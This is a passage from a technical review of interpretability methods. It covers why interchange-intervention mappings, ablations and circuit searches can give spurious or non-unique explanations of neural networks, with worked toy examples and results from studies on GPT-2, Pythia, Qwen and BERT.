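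The first assumption is that the possible inputs can be listed one by one, which is true of text. The second is that different inputs produce different hidden states at every layer. Sutter and colleagues show that randomly initialised transformers meet this assumption with probability 1, ignoring rounding. The third is that, for each possible answer, every layer has a hidden state that leads to it. This can fail in some language models, though they consider it reasonable in practice. The fourth is that the network is large enough to give each variable its own unit, in the right order, with a unit to spare in each layer. The fifth is that the network solves the task.

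The proof first recodes the hidden states so that each coordinate alone identifies the whole state. This is possible because there are countably many states and uncountably many real numbers to label them with. Each coordinate then contains enough information to compute any variable in the algorithm.

Swapping one coordinate now usually creates a combination that no input produces. The mapping has to translate this combination back into a hidden state, which has not yet been specified. The proof assigns it an unused hidden state from which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. Each answer has uncountably many such states and only countably many combinations need one, so each combination can have its own and the mapping stays invertible.

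Interchange accuracy is then 100%, but the mapping amounts to a table of the algorithm's answers, and the network only converts each chosen state into an answer. The theorem does not prove that anyone could learn such a mapping from a limited number of examples, or that a learned one would work on new inputs.

### Near-perfect scores on untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues tested this with a reversible neural network as the mapping. On hierarchical equality, rotations again did much worse in the third layer of a trained network, but the nonlinear mapping was nearly perfect in all three layers. The variables therefore seemed to disappear in later layers only because the mapping was restricted to rotations. On untrained networks, the most complex mapping still scored more than 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

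The mapping did not fit one algorithm, which stores a copy of the first object and does all the comparisons at the end. Accuracy for that algorithm stayed near 50%. The mapping could fit 1,000 training examples with over 99% accuracy, but it did not exceed 55% on the full training set of 1.28 million. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the mapping's limited capacity. A perfect mapping may therefore exist but be too complex for a given search to find.

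They also tested Pythia language models on sentences that mention two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and end with "Kristi gave it to", where the correct answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one yes-or-no variable, which records whether the names recur in their original order. Of the four model sizes, only the larger two, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet the nonlinear mapping reached 100% on randomly initialised models of every size.

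The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer mapping was nearly perfect from the start of training to the end. Rotations were nearly perfect only in the fully trained model.

An untrained model can get a perfect score because interchange accuracy is measured only on runs with a swap, where the mapping can supply the state that gives the right answer. If the base and donor were the same prompt, the swap would change nothing and the model would give its usual answer, which may well be wrong. An interchange accuracy above the model's ordinary accuracy is therefore a warning sign. Sutter and colleagues note that interchange accuracy sometimes exceeded ordinary accuracy with rotations too.

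### New sentences and new names

These mappings generalised beyond their training examples. The hierarchical equality tests used newly generated objects, and the language-model tests used sentences absent from the training data. Testing on held-out inputs is the usual protection against overfitting, but a mapping that found the algorithm in an untrained network would have passed.

The test sentences reused names from the training data. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, they could no longer align the algorithm with the untrained 410-million-parameter model, a failure that had not appeared when only the sentences differed. On the trained model, the nonlinear mapping was still perfect and rotations still scored reasonably well.

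Testing on held-out inputs can catch some spurious mappings, but this depends on knowing what to hold out. In the hierarchical equality task, the test objects were already new, and the mapping still scored more than 80% on untrained networks. Passing such a test therefore does not show that the network computes the proposed variable.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

The theorem relies on very flexible mappings, but simple ones can also fail to rule out many explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute "exclusive or", which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. The network had two hidden layers of three units each, small enough for them to search the possible explanations systematically.

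| What they counted | Criterion | Number that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits | Compute the function perfectly on their own | 85 |
| Interpretations of those circuits | Assign a logic gate to each unit, consistent with its activations | 45,543 |
| Mappings from two candidate algorithms to groups of neurons | Have perfect interchange accuracy | 159 |

The 159 mappings included perfect ones for each algorithm in several places. In a similar network, the researchers tested all 56 formulas for the function up to a certain depth, and four aligned perfectly. These mappings only assigned ranges of neuron activations to 0 or 1, without any learned nonlinear code.

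Some of the 45,543 interpretations differ very little. For example, in one interpretation of a circuit in the similar network, a unit computes "or", while in another it copies its first input. These two gates give different outputs only when the first input is 0 and the second is 1, which never happens in the circuit. But this does not account for the mappings, because they also had to give the right results when researchers swapped states.

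As the networks' hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

Méloux and colleagues found that training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. This is encouraging for tests that use several operations, but they changed what the network had to learn and did not test an explanation on a held-out operation. Their networks are also far smaller than language models, where an exhaustive count is impossible and researchers have to compare circuits from different searches.

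### Reading a shared variable into local channels

The same freedom can make local channels look like a shared interface. In Network B, "double" reads $b_1$ and "add three" reads $b_2$, and both units hold the stored number $x$. One possible algorithm has a single shared variable $v$, from which it computes $2v$ and $v + 3$.

Rotating Network B's state by 45° gives one coordinate proportional to $b_1 + b_2$ and another proportional to $b_1 - b_2$, which is always zero on ordinary prompts. If the base stores 4 and the donor stores 7, copying the donor's first coordinate into the base changes both units to 7, and the answers become 14 and 10. The shared algorithm therefore has 100% interchange accuracy, even though the operations read different units.

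A nonlinear mapping can do this even when the copies use different codes. Suppose $b_2$ holds $x^3$ instead, and "add three" takes the cube root before adding. The natural states now lie on a curve, so no single rotated coordinate can carry the whole change. But consider the invertible mapping

$$(b_1, b_2) \mapsto (b_1,\; b_2 - b_1^3)$$

The mapping's second coordinate is zero on every prompt. Copying the first coordinate from the donor changes the state from (4, 64) to (7, 343), and both operations again give the donor's answers. A researcher using this mapping would find a shared variable that a one-dimensional rotation would miss.

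In this result, "shared" describes the mapping's coordinates, not the network's connections. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) argues more generally that agreement under matching interventions does not establish where the network represents each variable.

In their 2023 experiments, Geiger and colleagues studied BERT, an early language model from Google, on pairs of sentences that differ by one word. They found a set of directions that aligned perfectly with one variable, whether the first of the differing words implies the second, as "dog" implies "mammal". But a further rotation split those directions into separate representations of the two words, with an interchange accuracy of 0.98. The same check on hierarchical equality found no such split, scoring 0.51. A perfect score for one variable therefore doesn't rule out separate components, which a second search can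 sometimes find.

### Restricting the mapping to linear functions

Sutter and colleagues suggest using linear mappings when there is reason to believe that the network encodes the relevant information linearly. Their results give this some support, because the accuracy of rotations followed the 410-million-parameter model's own performance much more closely than the accuracy of nonlinear mappings did, but they could not turn this observation into a formal argument. A linear search can also miss information that a network encodes nonlinearly, as in the example with $x^3$.

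Requiring the mapping to be linear does not prevent false positives either. A rotation is enough to find a shared variable in the original Network B. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues found misleading links between unrelated directions using linear mappings only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that matching an algorithm's behaviour under intervention is necessary for a faithful description of the network, but not sufficient.

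### Charging for complexity

Another response is to allow nonlinear mappings but prefer simple ones. The complexity needed provides information about the network. The untrained 410-million-parameter model needed a mapping with several layers, but one or two layers were enough later in training. A researcher could therefore plot interchange accuracy against mapping complexity for both the trained model and an untrained copy.

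Deciding how much accuracy justifies a given amount of complexity is difficult. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled answer, and Ma and colleagues' unexplained penalties show how much can depend on the choice. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring simple or sparse explanations did not narrow the candidates to one. In Network B, a preference for simplicity would even favour the wrong organisation.

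A simple recoding can also change the apparent algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example that amounts to hierarchical equality with 0s and 1s. One description stores whether the left pair is equal and whether the right pair is equal, then compares the two. Another stores whether the left pair is equal, together with the final answer. A single logic gate converts one description into the other, but changing the "left pair" variable changes the final answer only in the first.

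Which description is correct therefore depends on which interventions count as basic. Geiger and colleagues connect this to an old problem in philosophy. "Triviality arguments" convinced many that matching a system's states to a computation's states is too weak a standard for saying that the system implements the computation. Geiger and colleagues argue that generalisation and prediction offer the most productive approach to the question.

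### Holding out operations as well as inputs

A new operation tests a mapping's generalisation more strictly than new inputs do, because it can expose a mapping that gives correct answers only for the operations it was fitted on. Suppose a researcher fits a mapping to Network B using only "double". The table-like mapping in the theorem's proof could translate a swap into any unused state with $b_1 = 7$, such as (7, 100). "Double" would correctly return 14, but the held-out "add three" would return 103 instead of 10.

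Rotations leave a subtler problem, because two researchers could study the same network and reach different conclusions. If they may swap only one rotated coordinate, exactly two directions give perfect results for "double". One is $b_1$ alone, and the other weights $b_1$ and $b_2$ equally. On "add three", with 4 in the base and 7 in the donor, swapping along the first direction gives 7 and swapping along the second gives 10. A researcher who found the first direction could report local channels, and one who found the second could report a shared interface.

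Testing more held-out operations would not reveal the second researcher's mistake. The equal-weight direction produces the state (7, 7), which Network B also has on any prompt that stores 7, so every operation, tested or not, will give the donor's answer. Requiring swapped states to look natural would not help either. Grant and colleagues add a loss term when training alignments to address unnatural states, and test the alignments on held-out data. Such a constraint could block the construction in the theorem's proof, which relies on states that no input produces, but it would not rule out (7, 7), which ordinary prompts produce.

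Fitting the local algorithm as well is more informative. This algorithm has two variables, both normally equal to $x$, and changing the first affects "double" but not "add three". Network B matches it perfectly without any rotation. No mapping can make it fit Network A, because the single unit $a$ would have to equal both 7, for "double" to return 14, and 4, for "add three" to return 7.

This holds only if the researcher takes the state before the prompt names the operation, as Ma and colleagues did. If the state already contained the operation's name, a flexible mapping could supply 7 for "double" and 4 for "add three", and the local algorithm would appear to fit Network A too. A successful fit could also depend on a pathway that is inactive in ordinary use. If a shared algorithm and a local one both fit a network perfectly, high interchange accuracy for the shared one is not evidence that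 the network's operations read the same state.

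## Redundant components and circuits that are not unique

Ablation and path blocking don't depend on a learned mapping, so they avoid the problem of an overly flexible one. But a redundant route can still hide a component's role. Redundancy can also lead two researchers to find different circuits for the same task, with both circuits passing the usual tests.

### When either of two paths is enough

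Suppose a network can reach the right answer through two paths, A and B. The dependence is *OR-type* if either path is enough on its own and *AND-type* if the network needs both.

| Blocked | OR-type | AND-type |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Right | Right |
| A only | Right | Wrong |
| B only | Right | Wrong |
| Both | Wrong | Wrong |

A researcher who blocks one path at a time in the OR-type network would conclude that neither path matters. A fidelity test instead runs a circuit on its own. The circuit containing only A passes, and so does the one containing only B, although each leaves out half of the mechanism.

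The researcher could also start with both paths blocked and restore one. This brings back the right answer in the OR-type network but changes nothing in the AND-type network. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that removal recovers all the parts of an AND-type dependence but not of an OR-type one, while restoration does the reverse. Both methods find paths whose effects add together. Most methods for finding circuits use removal, so they tend to leave out spare paths.

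### A case in which single interventions are enough

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) analyses an OR-type network in an appendix. The input $X$ is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. Two units, $A$ and $B$, each copy $X$, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. The four candidate circuits contain neither unit, only $A$, only $B$, or both. Each candidate runs with every unit outside it set to 0, and its error is the average distance between its output distribution and the network's.

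On ordinary inputs, {A}, {B} and {A, B} all have zero error, so the test does not single out one correct circuit (the circuit is not *identifiable*). Choosing the smallest circuit would rule out {A, B}, the only complete one, and still leave a tie between {A} and {B}. Swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, so no rule that treats the two units alike can break that tie.

The tie disappears if the researcher also sets A or B individually to 0 or 1. When the input is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit {B} still outputs 0 because it does not contain A. If $p = 1/2$ and the researcher uses ordinary runs and the four interventions equally often, the errors are 0.7 for the empty circuit, 0.2 for {A}, 0.2 for {B} and 0 for {A, B}. Ablating A by setting it to 0 is informative even though the network's output does not change, because it makes the circuit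 {A} fail whenever the input is 1.

This proof assumes that the researcher already knows which units to test. In larger networks, redundant paths may operate only in certain contexts, and the appendix gives no method for finding interventions that separate them. The result also depends on which units are candidates. If a third unit copied the input but had no effect on the output, a circuit containing all three units would fit as well as {A, B}. Because the network performs only one operation, the proof identifies the units that contribute to its output but does not show whether several operations share them.

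### Two accurate circuits with little in common

Language models can also have more than one accurate circuit for a task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (*All Circuits Lead to Rome*, 2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that choose between two names, and penalised each new circuit for overlapping with those already found. Two of the circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, got every answer right but shared only 96. Each contained less than 4% of the model's connections.

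They conclude that several mechanisms support the task during normal operation, rather than some serving as backups that activate only after damage. But when the researchers removed the first circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, slightly below chance, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's connections remained. The circuits therefore do not behave like a simple OR, where either one is enough. The 96 connections they share, which were removed with the first circuit, may be essential, or the second circuit may work only when the rest of the model is switched off. High accuracy in isolation therefore does not show that a circuit can take over in the full model.

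In the same model, they found three connections whose importance could not be detected by removing one at a time. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to between 31% and 32%. The model therefore needs at least two of the three, rather than any one (an OR) or all three (an AND).

### Self-repair

In *self-repair*, later components compensate for an ablation. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues reported an early case in GPT-2 Small's circuit for choosing between names. When they ablated the attention heads that normally supply the correct name, "backup" heads took over. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation between the layers of Chinchilla 7B, a DeepMind model, and called it the Hydra effect.

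*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-2's score for the correct name normally exceeds its score for the other name by 2.57. Ablating the circuit's three main heads changes this margin by only 0.28, but ablating them together with eight known backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

The most recent measurement suggests that self-repair offsets less of the damage in larger models. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of task on six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. It compared ablations that each removed a direct contribution of 0.5 points to the margin. In the smallest model, the rest of the network restored about 0.55 points, slightly more than the ablation had removed. In the largest, the margin still fell by about 0.38 points.

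A single ablation should therefore be less misleading in the larger model, at least on this task, but the larger model still had backups. Under a stronger ablation, the 12-billion-parameter model lost 0.58 points, and the loss rose to 0.88 when Gupta and colleagues stopped selected backup heads from responding. The backups were also more spread out. It took one head to cover 90% of the positive response in the 1-billion-parameter model and 34 heads in the largest model.

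A model can partly recover from an ablation without having a spare copy of the information. Suppose one component adds 10 points to the correct answer's score, and a later one subtracts 40% of whatever the first adds. Removing the first component lowers the score by 6 points, not 10, because the subtraction disappears too. Gupta and colleagues found heads of this kind, which normally lower the score of the leading name. By lowering it less after the ablation, these heads offset about 73% of the removed contribution in the smallest model and just over 10% in the largest.

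### What an ablation puts in place of a signal

The choice of replacement value can change the result of an ablation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all the choices on one scale. For a pair of prompts with opposite answers, let $m$ be the midpoint between a neuron's two activations, and $\Delta$ its activation on the opposite prompt minus its activation on the original. Replacing the original activation with $v$ gives a *dose* of

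$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

The original activation has a dose of 1, the midpoint 0 and the opposite prompt's activation −1.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false counterpart. Replacing the 5 with the midpoint, 4, removes the neuron's information about which statement the model was given. Setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −4, four times as far from the midpoint as the false statement's activation, so zero ablation pushes the neuron far beyond "false" instead of removing its signal. Resampling, which copies the activation from another prompt, gives a dose that depends on the prompt chosen.

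Ahmad and colleagues used this scale to study self-repair in four models that judged statements true or false. They varied the dose in the one or two neurons that carried about half of the effect, and measured the contribution $E_r$ of each later component $r$. Between −1 and 1, the contributions roughly followed a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

Of the 81 components tested, 68 had a slope $\gamma_r$ reliably different from zero. In 52 of these, the slope was negative, so the component opposed the main signal, and its opposition weakened as the signal did. The paper argues that self-repair happens because this existing opposition weakens, not because another component switches on to replace the missing one. The straight lines support this for the true-or-false task. The proportion of opposing components may not be typical, because the paper selected components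 whose weights were linked to words about truth and falsity.

### Testing every subset of twelve neurons

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested how much of a causally important group of neurons is necessary. The study started from a demonstration by Goodfire, an interpretability company, in which removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a Lion King riddle from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz selected groups of 12 neurons in smaller models, rather than testing Goodfire's 18, and intervened on all 4,096 subsets of each group at the last token of the prompt.

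The first study asked Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two options. Setting the 12 selected neurons to zero lowered the model's preference for the correct option by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the same 12 neurons also lowered the preference by 24% on ten new questions. For eight of the original ten questions, at least two non-overlapping subsets of the 12 each produced half of the full effect.

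Zero ablation removed a nearly constant signal that the model needed, not information about a particular city, so these results are not good evidence that the neurons help the model recall capitals. Replacing the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions changed the preference by no more than about 1%. The activations barely varied between questions, with a typical deviation of 0.12 against a typical size of 2.53. A comparison with random neurons could not have revealed this problem.

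The second study used questions that require two facts, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The correct answer is Scar, and the intermediate answer is Simba. For each model, Yavuz started with 20 such questions and kept those that the model answered correctly with a sufficient margin, along with the two simpler questions that make them up. For each question kept, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question about the main character. The answer *switches* if the model then prefers "Simba".

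| Result | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers switched by all 12 neurons | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Answers switched by random neurons | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Neurons in the smallest subset that switched an answer | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Switched answers with non-overlapping alternatives | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

Two subsets with no neuron in common could each switch the answer in 17 of the 28 switched cases. Such pairs were more common when the model was less confident. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the correct answer's score was less than 4 points ahead, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger lead. Yavuz chose the 4-point cutoff after seeing some of the data.

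Simple arithmetic could explain the link to the model's confidence. Suppose each of the 12 neurons changes the correct answer's lead by 1 point. If the lead is 3.5 points, any four neurons can switch the answer, and the group contains three separate sets of four. If the lead is 6.5 points, the switch takes seven neurons, and 12 neurons cannot contain two separate sets of seven. The neurons' effects were roughly additive, so finding non-overlapping sets does not show that the model contains duplicate copies. The sets may be parts of a sum that is larger than it needs to be.

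Zero ablation and resampling gave similar results in the second study. Yavuz had used zero ablation to select a group of neurons in Qwen3-1.7B. Setting these neurons to zero reduced the correct answer's lead by 1.31 times its original size, and resampling their activations from another question reduced it by 1.37 times. The neurons were therefore sensitive to the content of the question. But copying activations from an unrelated two-fact question into the groups in the table also removed 85% to 92% of the lead, so part of the groups' effect was general disruption.

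The effects carried over to rewordings of the same question, and the ranking of the subsets barely changed (correlations of 0.97 to 0.98). The same neurons reduced the lead by 152% to 189% on their own question (a reduction above 100% switches the answer), but by only 9% to 18% on different questions.

Yavuz selected neurons mainly by their individual effects, so the groups could leave out a redundant pair in which neither neuron matters alone. The subset counts also cover only the 12 chosen neurons, and other neurons in the model might work equally well.

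### How redundancy changes a verdict about sharing

Redundancy can make a shared organisation look distributed and local channels look shared. Suppose two states hold a number that "double" and "add three" both need. In one network, both operations can read either state. In another, each operation reads its own copy, as in Network B. In a third, each state holds part of the number, and both operations need both parts. The table lists which operations fail when a researcher blocks the states.

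| Blocked | Interchangeable shared states | Local copies | Distributed parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First state | None | "Double" | Both |
| Second state | None | "Add three" | Both |
| Both states | Both | Both | Both |

Changing both states together makes the local copies look shared, as it did for Network B. A researcher who blocks the states one at a time would find no bottleneck in the network with interchangeable states and could call it distributed. Ma and colleagues' definitions do not clearly cover this network, which has no single bottleneck even though every operation can read the same states.

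Single interventions are enough for these three networks, but they would not be if each operation had a private copy and a private backup. Blocking any one of the four states would then change nothing, just as with interchangeable shared states. The researcher would have to block pairs of states to find that one pair stops only "double" and another stops only "add three".

### Testing combinations without testing all of them

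A set of $n$ components has $2^n$ subsets, which is 4,096 for Yavuz's 12 neurons, 262,144 for Goodfire's 18, and about $2.2 \times 10^{43}$ for the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 Small. Even in networks with a few units per layer, Méloux and colleagues had to limit their main count to circuits that left out more than 30% of the components.

Gong and colleagues' method, *conditional co-ablation*, reduces the computation needed by starting from components already known to matter. It ablates every other component twice, once with the known ones intact and once with them removed, and looks for components whose ablation has a larger effect the second time. For GPT-2's three main heads and 141 candidates, this takes 284 evaluations. The method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three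 heads that did similar damage did not reveal the backups, so the result depended on removing the three main heads in particular.

The method can fail if there are two complete backups. Suppose A, B and C are each enough to produce the answer. With A removed, ablating either B or C alone changes nothing because the other still works. Restoration handles this case because restoring any one of the three to a fully blocked network brings back the answer.

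Chen, Yang and colleagues combine removal and restoration. They classify connections found only by removal as AND-type, those found only by restoration as OR-type, and those found by both as additive. Combining the methods adds little computation to the search, but it can mislabel additive connections if one method is stricter than the other. Their analysis also assumes that the paths combine just before the output.

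Removing components one at a time and restoring them one at a time can both miss some combinations. Suppose A1 and A2 together are enough to produce the answer, and so are B1 and B2. Removing any one of the four changes nothing because the other pair still works. Restoring any one to a fully blocked network also changes nothing because its partner is still blocked. A researcher would have to intervene on pairs, and GPT-2 Small's attention heads alone form 10,296 of them.

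## When shared and local routing cannot be told apart, and what a report may claim

Each study so far ruled out some organisations and left others standing. The table compares seven of them.

| Study | Intervened on | Held out | Rival excluded | Rival that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | A fitted code in one hidden state, and paths from it | Operations, sequences, templates, a task family | A code that stores only the current answer | Separate copies that always agree |
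| Lu and colleagues | The state at GPT-2's control token | Questions | An untrained signal that works equally well at other sites | Separate copies of the numbers behind one selector |
| Sen Sharma and colleagues | Attention queries in Llama-70B | Other list operations | One filter for every list operation | A filter for selection, with other routes for counting |
| Elhelo and colleagues | Heads and neurons chosen for one fact in one format | Wordings and other facts | The chosen parts as a general reader for a whole format | One store with a reader for each fact and format |
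| Wang and colleagues | The choice of expert in all four layers | Pairs of number and operation | Experts that contribute nothing | Memorised tables, or operations spread over several layers |
| Sutter and colleagues | Learned coordinates in Pythia models | Sentences and, in one test, names | None, if the mapping is flexible enough | Almost any algorithm for the task |
| Yavuz | Every subset of 12 neurons | Rewordings and other questions | One indispensable set of neurons, in 17 of 28 cases | Duplicate copies, or parts of one large sum |

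The studies by Ma and Elhelo bear most directly on sharing in pretrained models, and their limitations are nearly opposite. Ma and colleagues varied the operation, but editing a code fitted to natural activations changes every copy of a number at once. Elhelo and colleagues could disable one format's components without disabling another's, but their training penalized components that several formats use, which steered the search away from them. A study could combine the two designs by searching without that penalty, changing the candidate components one at a time, and then testing operations not used in the search.

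### Copies, spare routes and readers

Copies that always change together give the same results as a shared interface. To change only one copy, a researcher first has to find it, for example by measuring how much each answer responds to a tiny change in each entry of the hidden state. In Network B, where each operation reads its own copy, the sensitivities to the two units are (2, 0) for "double" and (0, 1) for "add three", which point in perpendicular directions. If both operations read the average of the units instead, the sensitivities are (1, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), which point the same way. This comparison works only for operations that need the same information. "Compare" also needs a second number, so its direction would differ from that of "double" even with a shared interface.

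Compensating routes can hide a bottleneck until researchers block them together. Ma and colleagues' results suggest where to start looking for these routes. They mapped the connections that carried their code's effect, using several random seeds, and the maps had an overlap of 0.83, so about 17% of the connections in a typical pair of maps appeared in only one. These connections may be noise or spare routes, and blocking them together with the stable ones would help to determine which.

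A shared store with separate readers can look like several stores, as in Network C. Disabling the store reveals that it is shared, because the fact then disappears from every format.

Another approach is to vary how models are trained. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) describes two models that first learned the same facts. One saw them only as statements, while the other also saw them in four more forms, such as "Capital of A: B". Both models then received identical training on new facts, all written as statements. In an experiment on capitals, both could complete those statements for nearly every fact tested, but they differed in retrieving the new facts through other forms. This difference must come from the earlier training. A missing mechanism for reading the facts explains it better than weak storage does. But the earlier training might also have taught one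 model to store each new fact in several places, so separate stores remain possible.

### What a bank of operations can separate

If a bank contains only "double" and "triple", the answer to one always determines the answer to the other. A code fitted to either operation will then predict both, whether the model's routing is shared or local. If the bank contains only "report the number" and "name the language of the prompt", a shared code saves almost nothing, so the comparison may favour separate codes even if the model keeps both pieces of information in one state.

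Ma and colleagues therefore chose operations that were related but not identical. For example, a small set could be "report A", "report B" and "compare A with B". A researcher can check beforehand whether the operations are too similar or too unrelated by measuring how well the correct answer to one predicts the correct answer to another.

Adding an operation to the bank can split a group of states that the study treated as equal, but it cannot merge states that the smaller bank already separated. Averaging over operations can still hide the new one's effect. If two states give identical answers to 19 operations and completely different answers to the twentieth, their average distortion is 0.693/20, or about 0.035 nats. That is a tenth of the distortion of Ma and colleagues' best code on Qwen.

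Rare answers are even easier to miss. If two distributions differ only in where they place 1% of the probability, the distortion for that operation is 0.007 nats. A study that limits the average distortion therefore also needs a limit for each operation, and a study of rare but important answers needs a measure that gives them more weight.

### Coordinates, mappings and scoring rules

An invertible change of coordinates, such as a rotation, preserves every prediction and every effect of transplanting the whole code. Predictions and whole-code transplants therefore cannot show that the number is stored in the code's third entry instead of in a mixture of entries. A researcher can either report only the subspace or tie the coordinates to the model's own neurons and attention heads.

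Comparing subspaces from different conditions is still informative. When Ma and colleagues replaced the words in their prompts with random symbols, the subspace turned by about 15° and transfer accuracy fell to about 78%. The code was similar in both conditions but depended partly on the wording.

An unrestricted mapping can make a shared algorithm fit almost any network. Researchers can limit this by fixing the type of mapping in advance, running the same search on an untrained copy of the model, and testing held-out operations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends restricting the allowed explanations when too many fit the same data, but using more varied interventions when a network has several mechanisms that are each sufficient. Dropping tests cannot rule out any explanations, because an explanation that matches all the results also matches any subset of them. Network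 B needs more varied interventions, since even a simple rotation makes the shared algorithm fit it.

A lead in description length can also depend on the coding convention. Suppose Shared predicts answers 0.04 nats worse than Local, but its complexity penalty is 0.25 nats smaller. Its total lead is 0.21 nats, and with enough data the confidence interval around that figure will be narrow. Yet a convention that scaled both penalties to less than 16% of their original size would put Local ahead.

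### Whether unnatural states are fair evidence

Changing one of two copies that always agree creates a state that no prompt produces. The dormant-pathway objection to using such states is that they may show what a network can do rather than what it does.

An unnatural state can also mislead because of its length. Suppose Network B has a third unit fixed at 4, and a later layer divides the state by its length, roughly as the normalisation steps in transformers do. The natural state (4, 4, 4) has a length of 6.93, while the altered state (7, 4, 4) has a length of 9. After the division, the copy that "add three" reads is 0.44 instead of 0.58, even though the researcher altered only the first copy. If the answer shifts, the researcher could wrongly conclude that "add three" reads the first copy.

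The argument for making two copies of the same information differ is that a researcher has no other way to find out which copy an operation reads. Such differences can also arise in ordinary use after an edit that changes only one copy.

Ma and colleagues suggest three checks that reduce the risk, which are replacing the state only partly, recomputing the normalisation, and measuring how unusual the resulting activations are. Replacing the state gradually can expose a hidden pathway that switches on at a threshold, because the answer will jump, but it will not expose a linear pathway. For example, in Makelov and colleagues' three-unit network, whose second unit is normally zero, the misleading transplant raises the output smoothly from 4 to 7.

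With such checks, unnatural states are fair evidence about connections and the effects of edits. To support a claim about ordinary prompts, the researcher should change the prompt naturally and block the model's own connections.

### A ladder of claims

Ma and colleagues ask three questions about prediction, control and natural use. The table restates these as claims and adds the much stronger claim that every operation passes through the code.

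| Claim | Evidence it requires | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A compact code predicts these operations | Low distortion on each operation, including held-out ones, and a shorter description than the rivals under several coding conventions | A held-out operation needs information that the code lacks |
| It controls them | One transplanted code gives the donor's answer on several operations, leaves unrelated answers alone and beats matched random donors | The transplant works for one operation only, or disrupts unrelated answers |
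| The model uses it for them | Blocking the model's own connections from the state removes the effect of an ordinary change in the prompt, while equally large blocks elsewhere do not | The effect survives even when the researcher also blocks likely spare routes |
| All operations pass through it | Every operation in a defined class fails under the block, and no other route can carry the information | One operation in the class still works |

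Even the third claim does not establish a shared interface, because the blocked connections may carry a separate copy for each operation. To claim sharing, a report also needs an intervention that could have separated the copies but did not.

Ma and colleagues consider it justified to write that "the Shared architecture is favored under the tested operation bank and coding contract", and that the interface mediates several of the tested operations. They reject the claims that the model has "one unique global workspace" and that "all downstream computation is routed through this interface". They conclude that, within the tested scope, the models "exhibit a compact reusable causal API", which is less cautious than the first wording they accept. The description-length comparison alone would not support this conclusion, so it depends on the transplants and blocked paths.

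A claim about "all operations" is especially hard to support. Ma and colleagues used 20 operations in each of three families. If those 60 were a random sample from a well-defined class, and blocking the interface disabled every one, the 95% upper limit on the share of exceptions would still be about 5%. For the 12 held-out operations alone, the limit would be 22%. Researchers usually choose operations by hand, so even these limits may be too low.

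How much the interface has to track also matters. When Ma and colleagues increased the number of distinct classes of state it had to maintain at once, success fell from above 0.9 with one or two classes to about 0.75 with eight and near 0.50 with 32. The limit may come from their fitted code or from the model itself. Either way, success on short prompts with little to track would not justify a claim about every prompt.

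### Four kinds of statistical error

The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Without correcting for multiple comparisons, they found regions that seemed to respond. The paper names four errors that can produce similarly misleading results in studies of neural networks.

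*Estimation error* arises when the result changes with the random seed, the dataset or the settings, or when researchers test many possibilities without correcting for the number of tests. A Sharedness Gain measured on only three task families is vulnerable to this. *Misspecification* means that even the best allowed explanation fits poorly. The distortions of about 0.34 nats in Ma and colleagues' comparison raise this concern, because the best of four candidates may still be a poor description.

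*Non-identifiability* means that incompatible explanations fit equally well, as Shared and Local do for Network B under whole-layer tests. The paper recommends reporting every explanation that fits, instead of choosing one. The fourth error is a *mismatch* between the claim and what the researchers measured, such as citing a short code as evidence that the model reads one internal state.

Running the full analysis on randomised networks can catch some of these errors. In one of the paper's experiments, probes on every layer of BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layer in 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Twenty copies can be enough for this test, since they allow a p-value as low as 1/21, or 0.048.

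The same control would suit the comparison of Shared and Local. If Shared led by as much on randomised copies of Qwen, its lead would probably come from the encoders or the scoring rule rather than anything the model had learned. A larger lead on the trained model would rule out that explanation, but the model could still be using separate copies of the interface.

### How much the analyst's choices change the result

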